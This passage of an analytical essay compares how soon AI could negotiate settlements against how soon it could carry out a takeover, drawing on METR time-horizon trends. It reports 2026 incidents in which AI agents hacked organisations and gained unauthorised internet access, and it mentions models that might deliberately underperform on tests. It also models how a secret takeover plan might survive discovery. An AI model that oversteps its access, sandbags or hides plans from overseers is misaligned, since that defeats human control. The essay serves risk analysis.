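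Exposure could have ended the Oslo channel, but probably not every chance of a settlement. Official talks were already under way in Washington, and both leaderships would still have had reasons to want an agreement. Nobody can know whether a second secret channel would have worked, and some opportunities for peace may come only once. Still, if a secret negotiation has a 50% chance of success and exposure only forces the parties to start again, they have a 75% chance of reaching an agreement within two independent attempts and about 88% within three.

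The negotiators in Norway were also hiding from outsiders, not from each other. Both sides wanted the talks to continue, so both helped keep them secret. An AI planning a takeover would have to hide from the people who run its computers and can turn them off. A settlement also has to become public before most people can carry it out, so the secrecy ends with an agreement that both leaderships are prepared to defend.

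### The AI incidents of 2026

Several AI systems acted outside their instructions in 2026, and their developers or other people found out. None of these incidents was a takeover attempt. In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

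The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic case in July, and Anthropic described its response on 31 August. The government website cases appear in Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

| Incident | Action | Discovery | Disclosure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
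| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some training for several weeks |
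| OpenAI agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI warned the agencies |
| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |

The government website incidents seem to have done little direct harm. Condon said they did not appear to involve the release of non-public information. Transluce, a separate evaluator, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

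Reports differ on what caused the September pause. Condon's article links it to the incidents involving government websites, since OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing them. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) relays OpenAI's later explanation that it paused because of the research model's internet access. The length given in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* implies that the pause began on 20 September, the day of the research model's action and five days before the announcement. OpenAI's explanation therefore fits the dates better.

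### Does discovery end the attempt?

In these cases, discovery led to pauses in work on the AI systems, but the work later resumed. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days in the autumn, and had already said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. President Trump, asked about AI safety during the September pause, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

If a secret plan can usually survive discovery, the earlier calculation underestimates its chance of success. Suppose the chance of discovery at each step is still 2%, but only one discovery in ten ends the plan. The chance of completing 30 steps then rises from 50% to 86%, and the chance of completing 300 rises from 0.1% to 22%.

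However, a pause could still set back a takeover plan. Before it resumed training, OpenAI tested its defences, repaired the flaws it found and blocked its research systems from the internet. A plan that relied on one of those flaws would have had to start again from a worse position. We also can't tell from the incidents whether a takeover plan would survive a pause, because there was no such plan to interrupt. If developers found evidence of one, they might delete the model rather than just pause its training. Or they might be reluctant to give up a valuable system over disputable evidence, as the committee was in *AI 2027*.

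How quickly people discover an action may matter as much as what they do afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days of its start. According to METR, about 1,200 agents were in the test and about 700 joined the attack. Grimes's formula gives 1,200 people who share a secret for five days about a 1 in 15,000 chance of leaking it. The attack became known much faster than the formula would suggest because its victim, Hugging Face, could notice it. Grimes deliberately left that possibility out of his calculation.

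Other actions took longer to come to light. Anthropic's models breached outside organisations in tests dating back to April, and the company disclosed the breaches at the end of July. OpenAI reviewed its systems' past activity after the Hugging Face attack and, by 23 October, had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A takeover that needed only a few days of secrecy could be over before a review like this began, but one that needed months would be more likely to be detected, especially now that companies are looking for such activity.

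The list of known incidents has the same weakness as Grimes's three conspiracies, since it includes only what someone discovered. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

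## How much of a lead could shorter horizons give AI negotiation?

If a takeover takes a hundred times as much skilled work as a settlement, and the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, AI would be able to negotiate the settlement about 27 months before it could carry out the takeover. But nobody has measured how much work either would take, and AI could even become capable of a takeover first if a settlement has to be much more reliable than a takeover attempt.

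### Turning task length into time

Let H be today's time horizon and D its doubling time in months. After t months the horizon is H × 2^(t/D), so it reaches a task of length T after D × log₂(T/H) months. If a settlement has length A and a takeover has length B, the lead is the difference between the two waiting times:

lead = D × log₂(B/H) − D × log₂(A/H) = D × log₂(B/A).

Because H cancels out, the lead doesn't depend on how capable today's models are. An error that scales all the human times by the same factor cancels out too.

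| Length of takeover relative to settlement | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 19 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 times | 29 months | 40 months | 70 months |

The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that both abilities grow at the same rate, and that the same success rate is good enough for both.

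### How fast are horizons growing?

The seven-month figure comes from METR's first data set, which covered models released between 2019 and early 2025. In its January 2026 revision, METR put the doubling time for the whole period at 196 days, or about six and a half months. For models released since 2023, it found 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. The 89-day figure covers only models released since 2024 and depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gave 109 days for the same period.

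A later calculation hardly changes the longer trends. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026 gives a doubling time of 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. Four months is therefore a reasonable central figure. Seven months would fit only if progress slowed to its earlier average.

Doubling times are also more robust than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That would change a 27-month lead by less than three months. The analysis did not test for the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could alter the doubling time.

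The formula also treats every doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the range that matters for settlements and takeovers, the usual assumption held fairly well. But models passed through the easier range fairly recently. METR's horizon is about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so trends that include the period between those models may make progress on long tasks look too fast.

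Progress may instead be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is helping the company develop better AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By a rule of thumb Naam describes, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If that rule also applies to Anthropic's version of the index, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months, and the 27-month lead to about 14.

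METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the doubling time will keep shrinking. Suppose the first doubling after AI masters settlements takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A hundredfold difference in length then gives a lead of 20 months, instead of the 27 it would give if every doubling took four months. A thousandfold difference gives 26 months instead of 40. With these shrinking doubling times, the lead could never exceed 40 months, however large the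 difference in length.

OpenAI's records of its own research provide a check outside METR's tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents' success rate on such tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on these tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. Fitting a Weibull curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. The estimate is rough because the March horizon is well below the lengths of the tasks used to calculate it. Naam found much slower growth in the 80% horizon from June to October than expected from METR's trend.

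### How long are the two tasks?

The lengths below are guesses, with the reasoning behind each. They count the work of one person, except in the last row.

| Undertaking | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Business contract | A day or two of preparation and bargaining | 10 |
| Pay agreement | The invented example from the start | 100 |
| Trade agreement | A chief negotiator working half-time for 18 months | 1,500 |
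| Coup by insiders | An organiser working half-time for seven months, about as long as Portugal's officers took | 600 |
| Takeover on the scale of *AI 2027* | A hundred skilled people working for three years | 600,000 |

Dividing the shortest takeover in the table by the longest settlement gives a ratio of 0.4, so takeover would come first by about five months if horizons doubled every four months. Dividing the longest takeover by the shortest settlement gives a ratio of 60,000, so settlement would come first by more than five years. A hundredfold difference is near the middle of this range, but it has no stronger support than that.

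The 600,000 hours probably overstates the length of the task, because METR doesn't count separable work as one long task. Much of a large takeover might consist of separate pieces, such as breaking into many computers. If only 1% of the work formed a chain in which each part depended on the last, the relevant length would be 6,000 hours. A trade agreement can be divided too, since specialists can negotiate the chapters on fish and banking separately. The chief negotiator's work is harder to divide because it consists largely of trading a concession in one chapter for a gain in another.

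The figure of 600 hours for a coup may be too low, since an AI might first have to gain the position that insiders start with. But an AI that already ran a country's military networks would already have that position.

### If bargaining and takeover improve at different rates

METR's main measurements come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, mathematics competitions and scientific questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by screen and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR described this field as about two years behind. At four months per doubling, the formula gives nearly the same lag, 21 to 27 months.

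If bargaining were as far behind software as computer use was, and takeover depended mainly on software, the delay would cancel most or all of the lead from a hundredfold difference in length. But some negotiations might be easier for AI than their length suggests. Epoch AI notes that AI can quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read, which could help in a negotiation that depended on knowing thousands of pages of earlier treaties.

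Horizons can differ in their growth rates as well as their starting points. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system doubled its horizon only about every 20 months. When the rates differ, H no longer cancels out. Suppose an AI has a 16-hour horizon for both abilities today, a settlement takes 100 hours and a takeover takes 10,000 hours.

| Doubling time for bargaining | Doubling time for takeover skills | Settlement possible after | Takeover possible after |
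|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 11 months | 37 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 11 months | 186 months |
| 20 months | 4 months | 53 months | 37 months |

In the second row the lead is more than 14 years, while in the third the takeover comes 16 months earlier than the settlement.

The way companies train AI gives some reason to worry about the third row. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A program can confirm within seconds that a hacking attempt has worked, but it may take decades to learn whether a treaty was wise. However, a takeover also requires judgement about people, and AI can practise bargaining in games with clear scores.

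OpenAI's results by type of work suggest the opposite. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% on communication tasks, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. But writing to colleagues differs from bargaining with an opponent, and the communication tasks may have been shorter. METR notes that its benchmarks leave out most key management skills, which presumably include much of what a negotiator does.

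### How reliable does each have to be?

A government might refuse to let an AI conclude a treaty unless it was 99% reliable. An AI that wanted power might attempt a takeover at much lower odds of success, unless it was fairly content with its position or expected severe consequences from failure. Comparing the two requires converting the length of each task into the 50% horizon an AI would need to do it at the required reliability. The table does this for a takeover that takes 100 times as long as a settlement, assuming horizons double every four months. A negative number means takeover comes first.

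| Reliability needed for settlement | Reliability needed for takeover | Lead with a constant hazard rate | Lead with a falling hazard rate (shape 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 27 months | 27 months |
| 80% | 50% | 20 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 50% | 2 months | −14 months |
| 99% | 10% | −5 months | −26 months |
| 50% | 99% | 51 months | 67 months |

These differences are larger than any plausible error in the doubling time would produce, but they are less certain than they look because METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR still expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the ones it reports.

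Most negotiators probably don't need to be 99% reliable at the whole task, though. A failure to agree usually leaves both sides free to try again. A government cannot tolerate a signed treaty that gives away something vital, but officials can check for that before signing, and checking a text is a much shorter task than negotiating it. If people reviewed every commitment, an AI that produced an acceptable treaty half the time could be very useful, and the first row would be closer to the truth than the third. An AI with authority to sign by itself would still need to be 99% reliable.

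Repeated attempts can also shorten the lead. If seven independent takeover attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. The attempts could come from different AIs. But after one failed attempt, companies and governments would probably strengthen their defences against the rest.

The risk of discovery, on the other hand, could extend the lead indefinitely. At the 2% risk per step used earlier, a plan with 100 secret steps succeeds at most 13% of the time, however long the AI's horizon on ordinary tasks becomes. To raise that chance, the AI would have to get better at hiding or find a plan with fewer secret steps.

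### How much of the lead could people use?

The useful part of the lead is the time left after an institution has adopted an AI negotiator and used it to reach an agreement. If a trade ministry took a year to adopt one, and its first agreement took the average 18 months from opening talks to signature, a 27-month lead would run out three months before the signing. A 40-month lead would leave ten months. A company that adopted an AI negotiator in three months and closed a contract in one would still have 23 of the 27 months left.

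AI might shorten the talks, but much of the delay in trade negotiations comes from domestic politics, which a better negotiator may not be able to speed up.

Adoption in diplomacy seems to be at an early stage, with organisations exploring tools to summarise positions but still far from letting AI bargain. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes work in Bonn by ComplexChaos, a company that uses OpenAI's models to make complicated information easier to follow. Senior staff from the World Trade Organization, the International Labour Organization and other bodies were exploring whether such tools could support coordination in other fields, including public health.

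Diplomats can also only use models that companies have released. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased internal models. A takeover could begin inside the company that built the model, before the model is released. If released models are six months behind internal ones, people outside the companies lose six months of the lead.

### Should people speed up coordination tools?

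Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks that useful tools for cooperation could come soon. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gives two reasons. AI can process large amounts of information quickly, which would make negotiations with many parties more manageable. And an AI that is secure enough could act as an intermediary for information the parties are afraid to show each other. In the bicycle sale, the seller could tell it that she will accept £60, and the buyer that he will pay £100. It would then tell them that a deal is possible, or suggest a price, without revealing either limit.

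Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) adds a tool that would answer questions about the future as well as the best human forecasters do, and another that would explore the likely consequences of a proposed action. The two fishing countries could use the first to estimate whether the fish will move north and the second to see how each quota would work if they did.

The best argument for this position is that none of these tools has to negotiate a whole treaty. People can do the parts that require long plans and authority, and leave the shorter ones to AI. At a four-month doubling time, splitting a 100-hour negotiation into 10-hour pieces that people connect would let AI do its share about 13 months sooner. Institutions that start practising with such tools now could also avoid some of the year's delay in the ministry example. Forethought concludes that people should do more to bring about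 these tools.

One reply is that agreements often fail for reasons that better analysis wouldn't fix. Canada and its partners abandoned many trade talks because of coups, elections or weak interest in a deal, and an intermediary can't find a price that satisfies both sides if none exists. The more serious reply is that tools that help governments find allies would also help plotters, or AI systems seeking to conspire with each other. Forethought accepts that speeding up coordination in general is risky, so it favours particular tools that help defenders more than attackers, though it is not yet confident which tools those are. A hostile AI would also benefit from being the intermediary, since it would know every government's limits. The systems in *AI 2027* similarly used peace talks between their countries to make a bargain of their own.

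Others would expect the same general advance to produce both negotiating and takeover abilities, perhaps close together. METR's comparison of domains gives this view some support, since no field it examined showed clearly slower than exponential growth, and time horizons in most fields doubled within months. An AI that can keep track of a project for a thousand hours would be better at both negotiating treaties and plotting a takeover. And if AI soon does much of AI research, the remaining doublings could pass too quickly for any institution to use the time between them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects such an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, says that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects that the resulting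 systems could easily overpower humanity. Neither was discussing negotiation, and Mother Jones reports that most people in the AI safety community expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

Defenders of early tools can answer that abilities don't arrive at the same time just because they grow at similar rates. Computer use and software improved at about the same pace but remained two years apart. A short lead could also matter more if progress is fast, because governments might want to agree on limits before the most dangerous systems exist. But they would have less time to learn to trust the tools, so this argument is strongest for tools that people adopt in advance.

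### A matched test

Researchers could learn more by comparing the two abilities in one simulated world. For example, the world could have five towns that share an electricity grid. The tested AI would represent one town, and other AI systems would represent the rest, with the same private interests in every run. In the cooperative version, the tested AI must get all the towns to sign a plan for sharing power. In the adversarial version, it must gain enough control of the grid that the others can't take it back.

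Both versions would start with the same resources and require the same number of dependent steps (5, 10, 20 or 40). In half of the runs, the other towns would inspect messages at a fixed rate. An adversarial run would end if they discovered the takeover plan, and a cooperative run would end if they discovered a confidential draft. People would attempt a sample of both versions to check that the two take about the same time. Testing both aims at all four lengths, with and without inspections, makes 16 combinations. About 100 runs of each would usually be enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 30% one, so each model would need around 1,600 runs. Repeating the test on successive models would show which ability develops first.

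| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Successive models master the cooperative version first, even at equal length and without a discovery penalty | Early coordination tools, with a lead that does not depend on takeover being longer |
| Both versions get harder with length at the same rate, and models improve at both together | General gains, with any lead depending on how long real settlements and takeovers are |
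| A gap appears only when discovery ends the run | Early tools, but only while people are likely to detect a plot |
| Models master the adversarial version as early or earlier | General gains, with no lead unless real takeovers are longer |

The results would also provide a number to use in the formula. If a model had a 50% chance of completing 40 cooperative steps but only 10 adversarial ones, the fourfold difference would equal two doublings, or eight months at the current rate.

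The other towns would probably resist the adversarial plan more strongly, but the test should measure the effect of that resistance too. A bigger problem is that a model might refuse the adversarial task, or recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Either would make the lead look longer than it is. Researchers could count refusals separately from failures and include versions of the model that had not learned to refuse, but a model that hid its ability well would be hard to tell from one that lacked it.
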